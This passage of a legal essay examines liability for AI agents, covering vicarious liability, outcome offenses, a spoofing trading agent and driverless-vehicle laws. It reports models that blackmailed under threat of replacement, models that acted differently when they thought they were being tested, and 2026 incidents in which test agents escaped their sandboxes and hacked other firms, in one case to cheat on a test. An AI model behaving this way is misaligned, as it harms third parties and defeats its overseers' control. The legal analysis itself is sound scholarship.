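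The main objection comes from respondeat superior, the doctrine Diamantis wants to extend. Under this form of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong. O'Keefe points out that an agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. The words "just as if" avoid this difficulty through a fiction in which the court asks whether a human employee who did the same thing would have broken the law.

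O'Keefe accepts that such fictions can be useful. Nobody can prosecute the King of England, but lawyers can still discuss whether something he did was lawful. O'Keefe doubts that this fiction will remain useful as agents become less like people. An agent may soon copy itself and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase its own memory. A court would then have to imagine a human doing things that no human can do. The forged prescription doesn't raise this problem, since human pharmacists fill forged prescriptions too. The problem would matter much more if an agent split a transaction among a thousand copies, none of which did anything unlawful alone.

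The control test is also hard to apply to supply chains. The vendor trains the model and may earn a fee from every pharmacy that uses it, so it might count as an employer too. Diamantis himself has become more cautious about the general approach. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he lists criteria that any such liability model should satisfy, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most available ones fail them.

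### Writing the offense around an outcome

A legislature can avoid the question of who acted by specifying a result and the party liable for it. For example, a statute might provide that the holder of a pharmacy license commits an offense whenever a controlled medicine leaves the premises without a genuine prescription. The prosecutor would prove that the medicine left, that the prescription was forged and that the defendant held the license, regardless of whether a pharmacist, a trainee or an AI agent opened the cabinet. The offense in *Woodrow* came close to this because it consisted of having the tobacco. Texas has dealt with a similar problem by defining who or what counts as the operator of a driverless vehicle.

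Abbott and Sarch suggest a general version in which the law would designate a "Responsible Person" to answer for what each AI system does. They considered a public register of these people but thought the burden might outweigh the benefits, because the register might have to cover every system, since even a simple one can cause serious unforeseen harm. They prefer a default rule that makes the manufacturer or supplier responsible for a commercial product, and the owner, then the developer, then the user responsible for other systems. Under that rule, the pharmacy chain's vendor, not the chain, would answer for the forged prescription, so liability for an outcome offense does not necessarily fall on the deployer.

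Outcome offenses can make people liable for outcomes they had nothing to do with. If the offense is that medicine left the premises without a prescription, it is also committed when burglars force open the cabinet. Stephanie Sweet was in a similar position when her tenants smoked cannabis. A legislature can write exceptions for theft and sabotage, but each exception brings back the question of what the accused did or could have done.

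Legislatures would also have to rewrite their rules one at a time. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Rhode Island bill that took a quicker approach. It would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". A single provision would thus have identified the liable party and relied on existing law to define the wrongs. But the bill covered compensation for injuries, not penalties, and it kept the mental elements of those wrongs.

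### Giving the agent duties of its own

O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead to extend the law to AI agents by making them "legal actors". The law would impose duties on an agent and attribute its actions to the agent itself, but would not have to give it any rights. The law already separates rights and duties for small children, who have rights but few duties.

They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by pointing to what the tool can do. After a stabbing, we blame the person and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They see an agent that can read a statute and change its behavior accordingly as similar to that knife.

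On this approach, the pharmacy's agent is itself the violator. Somebody else still has to answer for the violation, because the agent has no money. O'Keefe and his co-authors would require developers and principals (the people or companies an agent works for) to ensure that their agents follow the law. They emphasize design requirements, particularly for government uses, where immunity often blocks lawsuits after a violation. Strict liability is one of several ways to enforce such an obligation, but treating an agent as a legal actor doesn't require it, so a legislature could adopt the whole proposal without holding careful deployers liable.

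Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal workable. Spanish investment funds and communities of property owners are not legal persons, but each has its own tax number, and claimants can sue and regulators can fine them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. An AI agent could likewise pay fines from a separate pool of assets, such as a computing budget held in escrow.

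Such a pool could protect the deployer. One feature Hernandez Delgado looks for in these legal forms is that individuals connected with the entity are not automatically liable. If lawmakers extended that protection to companies, the chain might set aside a modest sum for its agent and treat that as the most it could lose.

The paper is much more doubtful about the technical half. It cites an Anthropic experiment that placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and threatened them with replacement or gave them conflicting goals. The models sometimes used blackmail or leaked confidential documents, and explicit instructions against this only partly reduced it. In another experiment, five of 25 models behaved measurably differently depending on whether they interpreted the situation as a test or as real use. More encouragingly, most of the eight models in a third study refused over 90% of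 requests to help violate the laws of war, although the requests were blunt and easy to recognize.

These experiments used artificial situations, so they do not show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, but they suggest that good behavior in tests cannot guarantee good behavior later. If so, some law-following agents will break the law, and a legislature will still have to decide whether a deployer that bought a certified agent should pay.

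### A trading agent that manipulates a market

Selling painkillers without a genuine prescription is forbidden whatever the seller was thinking. Other rules are broken only by someone with a certain state of mind. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, give the example of borrowing a bicycle, which is not theft if the rider means to return it. Similarly, traders routinely and lawfully place and cancel orders, but placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them is spoofing, a form of market manipulation.

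Suppose an investment firm tells an AI agent to maximize profit. After months of trading, the agent learns to place large sell orders so that other traders expect the price to fall and sell their shares. It then buys those shares cheaply and cancels its orders. Nobody at the firm intended or foresaw this. When Navinder Sarao spoofed American markets, investigators could trace the orders to a strategy he had chosen, but here they would find only an instruction to maximize profit.

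A court could try to infer the agent's intention from its behavior. O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts cannot look inside human minds either and usually infer intention from circumstances. For an agent, the evidence might include its instructions, its training, the information it had and the reasoning it wrote down. Abbott and Sarch adapt a more precise test from the philosopher Michael Bratman, under which an actor intends an outcome if it watches for changes in circumstances and adjusts its behavior to make that outcome more likely. If the trading agent raises the price of its sell orders whenever a buyer's bid gets close, it is trying to keep them from being filled, which is good evidence that it never meant to sell.

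The method has limits. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so an innocent explanation from the agent should not clear it. Expert testimony may be expensive, and some cases are puzzling even when the facts are clear. Abbott and Sarch imagine a car that hits pedestrians because it is trying to reduce the number of shadows on the road. They suspect a court would call this intentional but leave the question open.

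A larger difficulty is that an intention in the agent is not automatically an intention in the firm. Diamantis would attribute the agent's intention to the firm using the "extended mind" thesis, the philosophical claim that aids such as calculators can be part of a person's mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* applies this thesis to companies and the algorithms they use for much of their thinking. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) then proposes formal measures of what a company knows when it relies on AI. If a court accepted this approach, it could convict the firm of deliberate manipulation even if nobody at the firm meant to manipulate anything. That is open to the objection that a dog's owner should not be treated as having bitten someone on purpose. It is also not strict liability in the ordinary sense, because the prosecutor still has to prove that the software had intent.

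Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than look for real intentions in software, which they think is a mistake. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law holds humans to negligence or strict liability, they would apply the same standard to AI. Their guiding idea is that nobody should get a "reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

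They defend this by arguing that the law considers what a person actually thought because doing so protects liberty. People who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may stop saying or doing lawful and useful things. A program has no liberty and nothing to fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

This is persuasive about the program but less so about the firm, which does have something to fear. Honest traders also cancel large orders, and the effect on prices is often foreseeable. A firm that might have to defend every cancellation could withdraw from useful trading. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, where a negligent defendant usually pays damages. Convicting a firm of an intentional crime because it was careless is a bigger step. The firm would still win if it had trained and supervised the agent properly, so the proposal makes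 deployers liable for negligence, not strictly liable.

The remaining option is to rewrite the rule without intent. How well this works depends on what is left when the intent is gone:

- **Fraud.** What remains is a false statement that obtains someone's money, which is harmful in itself. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a separate offense for agents, which they call "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. One version would apply if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Another would drop the mental element entirely.
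- **Unauthorized computer access.** What remains is entering a system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. But people and programs also stumble into systems that an administrator forgot to protect, so the rewritten rule would catch some trivial mistakes.
- **Spoofing.** What remains is placing orders and cancelling them, which is ordinary trading.

For spoofing, a regulator would have to replace the intent requirement with something measurable. It could, for instance, forbid a firm from cancelling more than a set share of its large orders within a second. Strict liability would suit such a rule because the regulator could tell from the records whether the firm broke it. But the rule would also penalize some honest traders, and an agent that maximizes profit might learn to manipulate the market while staying just below the limit.

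### Deterring the agent or punishing it

Abbott and Sarch call it a "Hard AI Crime" when a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Nerantzi and Sartor define the term more strictly. The agent must choose its own means to a goal that people have set, with no human involved in its decisions. Nobody behind it can have intended the crime or been reasonably able to foresee it. If the crime requires a particular purpose, the agent must have acted for that purpose. The spoofing agent meets all these conditions. Nerantzi and Sartor's *Crimes without criminals* (2025) sorts harms from AI into easy, medium and hard cases, and argues that only the hard ones leave a gap in culpability.

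They propose filling that gap with a separate system of sanctions whose only purpose is deterrence. They do not want to use strict criminal liability because they think it would compromise the principle that only the culpable deserve a criminal conviction. The proposed system borrows from economic theories of crime, which treat an offender as someone who compares expected gains with expected penalties. Engineers can build an agent that makes this comparison, which real people often fail to do.

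In the worked example, a trading agent gains 2 units of profit from honest trading and 10 from manipulation. The authorities detect manipulation one time in five, and detection reduces the agent's payoff by 2 units through lost reputation. Manipulation therefore yields 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6 units on average, so the agent manipulates. If detection also brings a sanction of 100 units, the average falls to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

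On these figures, any sanction above 38 units would be enough, but the result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the authorities caught only one manipulation in twenty, manipulation would still be worth 4.9 units on average under the same sanction of 100, more than twice the profit from honest trading. An agent that could influence its chance of detection would also have a reason to hide its actions. And the scheme works only on agents that include the sanction in their calculations, which Nerantzi and Sartor concede were still rare in 2024.

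Nerantzi and Sartor would require deployers to maintain a compliance mechanism where suitable technology exists. The agent could count expected sanctions as costs, have a module that overrides its unlawful choices, or combine the two. A similar proposal from a Max Planck Institute project, *AI Crime*, would base liability on fault, punishing only people who fail to install such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly. Yet Nerantzi and Sartor also write that users might ultimately pay the sanctions because they chose to use the agent, "regardless of their fault". For a firm that had installed everything required of it, this would be strict liability, though without a criminal conviction.

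Abbott and Sarch consider convicting the AI itself. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online black market. In 2015 Swiss police seized it along with its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. They later returned the program and everything but the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch do not think punishing such a system would be absurd. Losing a valuable system might make its owners and developers more careful, and a conviction might give victims some satisfaction. Strict liability would not be unfair to the AI, since it has no interests that punishment could harm.

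They reject convicting AI systems because legislatures would have to rework the voluntary act requirement and give the systems some form of legal personality, which might lead to further rights over time, as it did for corporations. Convicting software could also weaken the condemnation that a criminal conviction normally carries. They prefer to give the Responsible Person new duties of supervision, with criminal penalties for neglecting them.

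They discuss strict criminal liability for that person, perhaps with fines only, but have "serious reservations". They think it could be justified only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities, and they doubt that using AI is one. In some fields, it may soon be unreasonable not to use AI. They find strict liability less troubling in civil law. They wrote this in 2019, when they knew of no prominent Hard AI Crime, and they expected the balance to change if such cases became common.

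### Laws that bar "the AI did it" as a defense

Some American states already reject the defense that the software acted on its own. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a civil defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a defendant accused of violating the consumer protection statutes that a state agency enforces may not argue, as a defense, that generative AI made the offending statement or carried out the offending act.

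Neither law creates strict liability, because removing one defense does not relieve the other side of proving its case. Suppose a patient takes medicine that the pharmacy's agent released by mistake, falls ill and sues the chain for negligence in California. The chain cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted alone, but the patient must still prove that the chain was careless and that its carelessness made her ill. AB 316 expressly preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the chain can still use its test results to show that it took care. In the case of the unopened box there is no injured plaintiff, so AB 316 does not apply.

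Utah's provision does more to solve the problem of the missing violator, because it presupposes that an act by software can be part of a violation. But it does not change the elements of the violation. If a consumer statute forbids a business to knowingly mislead customers, the state must still prove that the business knew it was misleading them, and a false statement from its chatbot does not prove that knowledge.

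## Whether deploying AI meets the conditions for a public welfare offense

A legislature can hold a company liable for what its software does and still require proof of a guilty mind. Judges have accepted convictions without that proof mainly when six conditions were met: the defendant chose to enter a regulated activity, the activity endangered a public that could not protect itself, the defendant had notice that the rules were strict, violations were too numerous or too hard to prove, the defendant could prevent them, and the penalty was light. Whether deploying AI meets these conditions depends mostly on the job the deployer gives the system.

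Four examples show the range of violations. The pharmacy agent accepts a forged prescription. A robotaxi runs a red light. A retailer's AI tool for ranking job applicants has learned to mark down people with gaps in their work history, so it rejects far more women than men. Many discrimination laws forbid that result, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that the job justifies the criterion. Finally, an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as happened several times in 2026.

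### The intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models could hack, and had deliberately turned off the safeguards that its customers' versions have to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the break-in took place on July 11–13, and the company itself detected suspicious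 activity on July 19. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, first in April. Anthropic had given the models a practice target and told them that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

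In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation. In July it had mostly blamed an operational failure, because Claude seemed to have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and had acted recklessly.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had found its own way out. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison 2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*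 (2026). In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are poor evidence of how often an AI office assistant would break into a computer system. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

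### A regulated trade and a helpless public

The pharmacy chain needs a license to dispense medicines, and robotaxi companies commonly need a permit. Both chose to enter a trade with special rules, as Dotterweich did when he shipped drugs. The retailer chose to hire people, but nearly every business does that, so it is a stretch to call hiring a trade that one enters knowing the risks. Using software to rank applicants is more clearly a choice, and a legislature could regulate it separately.

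The laboratories chose a hazardous activity that had few special rules. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter urging federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most advanced models. Where no rules exist, laboratories lack the opportunity that Justice Frankfurter said drug sellers had to learn the rules before entering the trade.

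Robotaxis and painkillers clearly endanger the public, and a pedestrian cannot check a car's software before crossing the road. The danger from intrusions is also fairly clear, since even Hugging Face, which has a security team and its own AI monitoring, discovered the agents only after they had got in. The hiring tool is harder to classify. A rejected applicant never sees her score and can do nothing about it, but she loses a job opportunity rather than her safety. Sayre's groups of offenses included breaches of regulations for "well-being", which might cover her. But if "well-being" is read that broadly, it might cover almost any rule, which was Singer's complaint about the whole category of public welfare offenses.

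### Dangerous article or ordinary object

If AI resembles the drugs in *Balint*, anyone who uses it is on notice that strict rules may apply, but if it is more like the rifle in *Staples*, a user can break a rule in complete innocence.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared an AI model to a tiger in an interview for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). He said that someone who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, though he wasn't sure he would call these models tigers without locks. His comparison supports liability for carelessness rather than strict liability, because the owner he describes failed to lock the cage.

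Whether deploying a general-purpose model should alert the deployer to a risk of prosecution depends on how the model is deployed. People use chatbots to draft letters and summarize meetings, and nothing about those uses suggests such a risk. But some of the Claude models that attacked real organizations were production models that ordinary customers also use. They attacked because they had a hacking exercise to complete, an open connection and none of the usual cyber safeguards, and they worked at it for 10 to 34 hours per run.

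The facts of *Staples* are a better guide here than its result. Staples said he did not know that somebody had altered his rifle, whereas the laboratories removed the safeguards themselves and then told the models to hack. A company that does this knows it is handling something closer to a grenade, while an office worker who uses the same model with its safeguards in place is handling an ordinary object.

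In the other examples, any notice of regulation comes from the type of work and has little to do with AI. A pharmacy knows that the law controls narcotics, whether a pharmacist or an agent opens the cabinet. A robotaxi company knows that its cars must stop at red lights. Employers know that discrimination is illegal, though many would not guess that a gap in a work history could raise that issue. A furniture shop whose agent answers the mail has no comparable warning that a badly worded reply might be a crime.

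Notice can also grow over time. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. He offers this as a reason to treat a repeated intrusion as knowing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. That seems doubtful because, according to Johnson, prosecutors must show that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized. But *Balint* requires only awareness of handling something dangerous, and every laboratory that runs such tests has had that awareness since July 2026 at the latest.

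### Proving what nobody knew

Baron Parke's argument about the difficulty of proving knowledge applies differently to AI. Records of what a system did are often plentiful. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. But the records will not identify a guilty employee, because there wasn't one. Parke's rule mostly caught people whose knowledge was hard to prove, whereas applying it to AI would mostly catch companies that really did not know about the violation.

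The one good reason to keep the argument is that, if liability depends on knowledge, a deployer is safer from liability when it does not read its own logs. A rule that ignores what the deployer knew at least removes that advantage. Anthropic discovered the April intrusion only because it went looking in July, and perhaps nobody would have known about it otherwise.

The number of violations matters too. A large robotaxi fleet may commit many small traffic violations, and a court could not inquire into the company's state of mind for each one. A pharmacy chain with hundreds of branches is in a similar position. Intrusions by AI agents are still rare and serious enough for investigators to spend months on each, so the Court's answer in *Staples*, that juries can infer knowledge from the circumstances, works reasonably well for them. For the hiring tool, the retailer's intentions are of little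 use as evidence either way, because the selection rates for men and women show the pattern directly.

### Who has the power to prevent the violation

The defendant must be able to prevent violations while still carrying on a lawful business, and with no more care than, as Justice Jackson put it, society might reasonably expect. Otherwise every deployer would meet the condition, because any deployer can prevent violations by not using AI, just as a pharmacist can avoid forged prescriptions by closing the shop. The companies and people involved differ greatly in their ability to prevent violations within these limits.

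| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | The model, its training data and, if its contracts allow, customers' records | Its own inputs, outputs and records, but seldom the model's inner workings | One conversation or one ride |
| **Test** | Thousands of general tasks before release, but not each customer's setting | Its own kind of work, before launch and after updates | Very little |
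| **Restrict** | What the model will refuse, and which tools it supports | Which tasks, accounts, money and machines the agent can reach | Its own instructions |
| **Switch off** | A model it hosts, for one customer or all; not a copy that others run | Its own use, at any time | Its own session |

The intrusions suggest that inspection, which seems the most important of these powers, is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had complete access to its own models, but its audits before release did not reveal the risk of misconduct this severe. It took two months to reach its present view of why the models acted as they did. When it later simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably but cannot guarantee that a model will behave.

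A deployer can restrict the environment an agent runs in without understanding the agent itself. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it lists checks that it or Irregular could have made.

The power to prevent a violation also helps determine who should answer for a contractor's mistake. Meta pointed to Irregular, while Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Under the reasoning in *Park*, which did not accept delegation as an excuse, a laboratory that hires a testing company must check that the connection is closed, even though the contractor ran the environment and had at least as much power to close it. In the British incident, the AI Security Institute had the primary power to restrict the connection and had chosen to leave it open.

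OpenAI has a better claim that it could not have prevented the escape, because its agents used a previously unknown flaw. Its case is weaker for the intrusion that followed, because Hugging Face detected it before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own account mentions early signals that it might have acted on.

The delay also shows the limit of an off switch. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. These controls can shorten an attack once somebody notices it, but they could not stop the pharmacy's agent from releasing a box of painkillers, because that takes a few seconds.

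A robotaxi company that builds its own driving system has nearly all of these powers. The pharmacy chain can test its agent on old prescriptions and require a pharmacist to confirm every sale of strong painkillers. It has less control if the vendor updates the model overnight, because the results of its pre-launch tests may no longer apply to the agent it is using. A large retailer can compare the hiring tool's selection rates every month. Users have little power in any of the four examples. For instance, a robotaxi passenger can end the ride but cannot make the car detect a red light.

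### A small business that rents a model

Suppose a bakery with six employees rents an AI agent from a large lab to handle its purchasing. When a delivery is late, the agent finds the supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's system and looks up the order. Nobody at the bakery asked for this, and the agent has never done it before.

The bakery had little chance of finding the problem by testing. If the agent misuses a password once in every 10,000 tasks, and each task is independent, a trial of 200 tasks has about a 2% chance of revealing it, and the bakery would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. But if 10,000 small businesses each give the agent 20 tasks a day, it will misuse a password about 20 times a day, and the laboratory could notice the pattern within a week if it has permission to examine the records.

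The bakery could have restricted the agent by keeping it out of the old emails or requiring a person to approve every login. Krook doubts that approval works well in practice, because reviewing every decision would make an agent very slow and it is often unclear in advance which decisions are critical. People who supervise a reliable machine also tend to stop paying attention, so a baker who approves forty logins a week will probably approve this one.

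Holding the bakery liable might still make sense if the laboratory agreed by contract to repay any penalty caused by the model. The laboratory would add the expected cost of these penalties to its price. It can see the model's failure rate, so it could estimate that cost far better than its customers can.

The bakery may struggle to recover a fine from the laboratory. It accepts the laboratory's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms may well limit the laboratory's liability or shift costs onto the customer. Courts are often unwilling to let a convicted company recover a criminal fine from someone else, though they may be more willing if the company was not at fault. No contract can transfer the conviction itself. Product liability would not solve the problem either. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*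 describes a bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm as they can sue makers of other products, but the bakery's agent may have harmed nobody.

A statute could shift liability from the bakery to the laboratory, which the contract cannot do. The drug law in *Dotterweich* protected a dealer who held a signed guaranty from the supplier. Under a similar rule, the bakery would escape liability if the laboratory had guaranteed that the agent would not enter other people's systems without permission, and the laboratory would be liable if the guaranty was false. This would work less well for agents than for drugs, because customers change agents after they leave the laboratory by giving them new tools and instructions. A laboratory would therefore probably guarantee only a narrow set of approved uses, but a bakery could still protect itself by choosing one of those uses.

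### Krook's division between users and developers

Krook's proposal partly follows these differences. It would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks and developers strictly liable for systemic ones, meaning large-scale harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. The bakery would be a user in his sense. He would also consider a separate crime of deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, though he worries that it might apply to legitimate researchers.

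For users, Krook borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971, treating the person who releases an agent as its keeper. The Act concerns compensation for damage, not punishment. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for damage it does even if that tiger had always been gentle. The keeper of an ordinary animal, such as a dog, is generally liable only if he knew of the characteristic that made it dangerous. Krook's proposal for users is closer to the rule for dogs, since it depends on what people know about agents of that kind.

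He acknowledges that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and that if misconduct is random and sporadic, its user could hardly have known of the danger. Courts would then have to ask whether the misconduct was foreseeable, which strict liability was meant to avoid. The result also depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk. Everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes, so the bakery is liable for everything if that knowledge is enough. But if it must know of a specific risk, such as an agent reusing a password from an old email, it is liable for almost nothing, because few small businesses know that this can happen. The proposal works best when the risk is both specific and well known, as it is for a pharmacy that expects forged prescriptions.

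Krook models developers' liability on chemical manufacturing, where strict liability applies to substances that get into rivers or the air. He thinks strict liability would push laboratories to take more care over agents that escape their control. But he notes that more than twenty years of research have not stopped people from tricking AI systems into ignoring their safeguards, and that developers could say they are already trying.

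The comparison with chemicals is most convincing when the violation is an identifiable event. A court can establish that a solvent reached a river or that an agent left its test environment. "Systemic risk" is much vaguer, and it is hard to say on what day a company violated a rule against it.

### A light penalty for a serious crime

A fine for running a red light is unproblematic, since human drivers get one too. The pharmacy offense is more troubling because the maximum sentence in *Storkwain* was two years in prison. A company cannot go to prison, so part of Sayre's objection doesn't apply when the chain is the only defendant, but it does if prosecutors charge a manager. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, due process in the United States generally limits such sanctions when they rest only on a person's "responsible relation" to the wrongdoing, without some personal blame.

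Even a small fine over the hiring tool might carry considerable stigma. People who hear that a court has convicted a retailer of discriminating against women will assume that someone there wanted to exclude women. A civil penalty for using an unjustified criterion would describe the violation more accurately.

Breaking into computers is the hardest case. Johnson recounts that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison describes well how serious the conduct was, but it also implies that the employee knew what he was doing. Alston & Bird (2026) is more careful, writing that a human who *knowingly* broke into computers this way would commit a crime. A human tester whose employer had wrongly told him that every machine he could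 reach was part of an exercise might have a defense, at least until he realized the truth. Ohm's comparison therefore fits OpenAI's agents, which left their environment to cheat on a test, better than it fits the early stages of Anthropic's incidents.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that no criminal charges had followed, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The company also faced a civil lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

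Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable only if they lacked reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known what their system could do, so their liability would not be strict. The standard for operators is less clear. In Mills's summary, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. If the recklessness can be the agent's own, the operator need only know that it is running an agent, which comes close to strict liability. Anthropic has already described its own models as reckless. A Chinese-language report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*) gives a narrower version, in which the operator must know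 that its agent will cause such damage. The same report cites Murphy as saying that executives might face jail, which would be a reason to prefer the narrower version.

A light penalty for hacking itself would brand a company as a criminal intruder for something it did not choose, and would punish a serious break-in like a parking offense. It makes more sense to punish a different act. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause cyber harm. A legislature could go further and penalize any laboratory whose agent reaches the public internet during a closed hacking test, without proof of fault. The company would then be convicted of what it did, which was to lose control of a dangerous test. This offense would not cover the British incident, because the institute deliberately opened the connection. That incident would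 need a rule about supervision.

### Which uses fit the category

The robotaxi that runs a red light fits best, because it meets all six conditions and the company that pays the fine can usually change the software. The pharmacy agent fits nearly as well if the penalty is a fine. The condition it meets least well is the deployer's power to prevent violations, since even a thoroughly tested agent will miss some skilled forgeries, as a pharmacist would.

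Discrimination by the hiring tool does not meet the conditions for a public welfare offense. Whether a hiring criterion is justified is often a matter of judgment, an accusation of discrimination is grave, and a small employer hires too few people to detect a pattern. A narrower duty would meet the conditions, such as requiring large employers to measure and report their selection rates.

When an AI agent breaks into computers, charging its deployer with hacking does not meet the conditions for a public welfare offense, whoever the deployer is. An offense of failing to contain an agent would meet them for laboratories that test hacking ability, once those laboratories have written rules to follow.

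Whether the bakery meets the conditions depends on how it uses the model. When its agent logs in to a supplier's system, the bakery has little warning and little chance of discovering the problem, so strict criminal liability would be inappropriate. The bakery would meet the conditions if it used the same model to print its labels and the model left the nuts off a list of ingredients. Selling food has been regulated for well over a century, customers with allergies depend on the label, and the baker knows what went into the cake and can read the label before selling it.

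## How driverless vehicle laws assign traffic violations

When a robotaxi runs a red light, there is no driver to ticket. Several legislatures have therefore made a company responsible for traffic violations by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while switched on. These laws are the closest existing model for making AI deployers liable in general, but they differ on what that responsibility involves.

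Suppose a police officer sees an empty robotaxi run a red light without hitting anyone. The company that operates it had tested its cars thoroughly. A human driver would owe a fine regardless of their state of mind. The table compares how five laws treat the company.

| | Who counts as the driver | Who gets the penalty or notice | Does fault matter? | Defense in the text | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
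| **Texas, 2017 law** | The owner of the driving system | The same owner | Not mentioned | None | The ordinary traffic penalty |
| **Texas, 2025 law** | The driving system itself | The company with state authorization, or else the vehicle's owner | Not mentioned | None | A citation, with no stated effect |
| **Arizona** | The driving system itself | Whoever filed a written statement with the state | Not mentioned | None | A citation or other penalty |
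| **California** | The notice law names nobody | The manufacturer | No | The manufacturer may dispute the violation | No fine, but a review that can affect its permit |
| **Britain, 2024 Act** | The person in the driving seat, if any, who is immune for how the car drives | An authorized company | No | Only that a licensed operator's breach was the whole cause | Orders, a civil penalty or loss of authorization |

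### Texas makes the software the operator

The 2017 Texas law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code § 545.453* (2024), treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system was driving, even if the owner was not in the car. This rule applied "solely" to judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws.

Treating the owner of a driverless car as its operator is the simplest way to determine who committed a violation when no one was driving. The operator must stop at a red light, so if the car runs one, the owner has broken the rule. A court does not need to decide whether software can act, or to imagine a human employee in its place. Minor traffic rules usually require no proof of a mental state, and under those rules the owner is guilty however carefully it tested the car.

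The law was less clear about who owned "the automated driving system". A company that builds its own system and runs its own fleet plainly owns it. But someone who buys a self-driving car may own the sensors and hold only a license for the software, and the section did not specify whether the buyer or the developer was then the owner.

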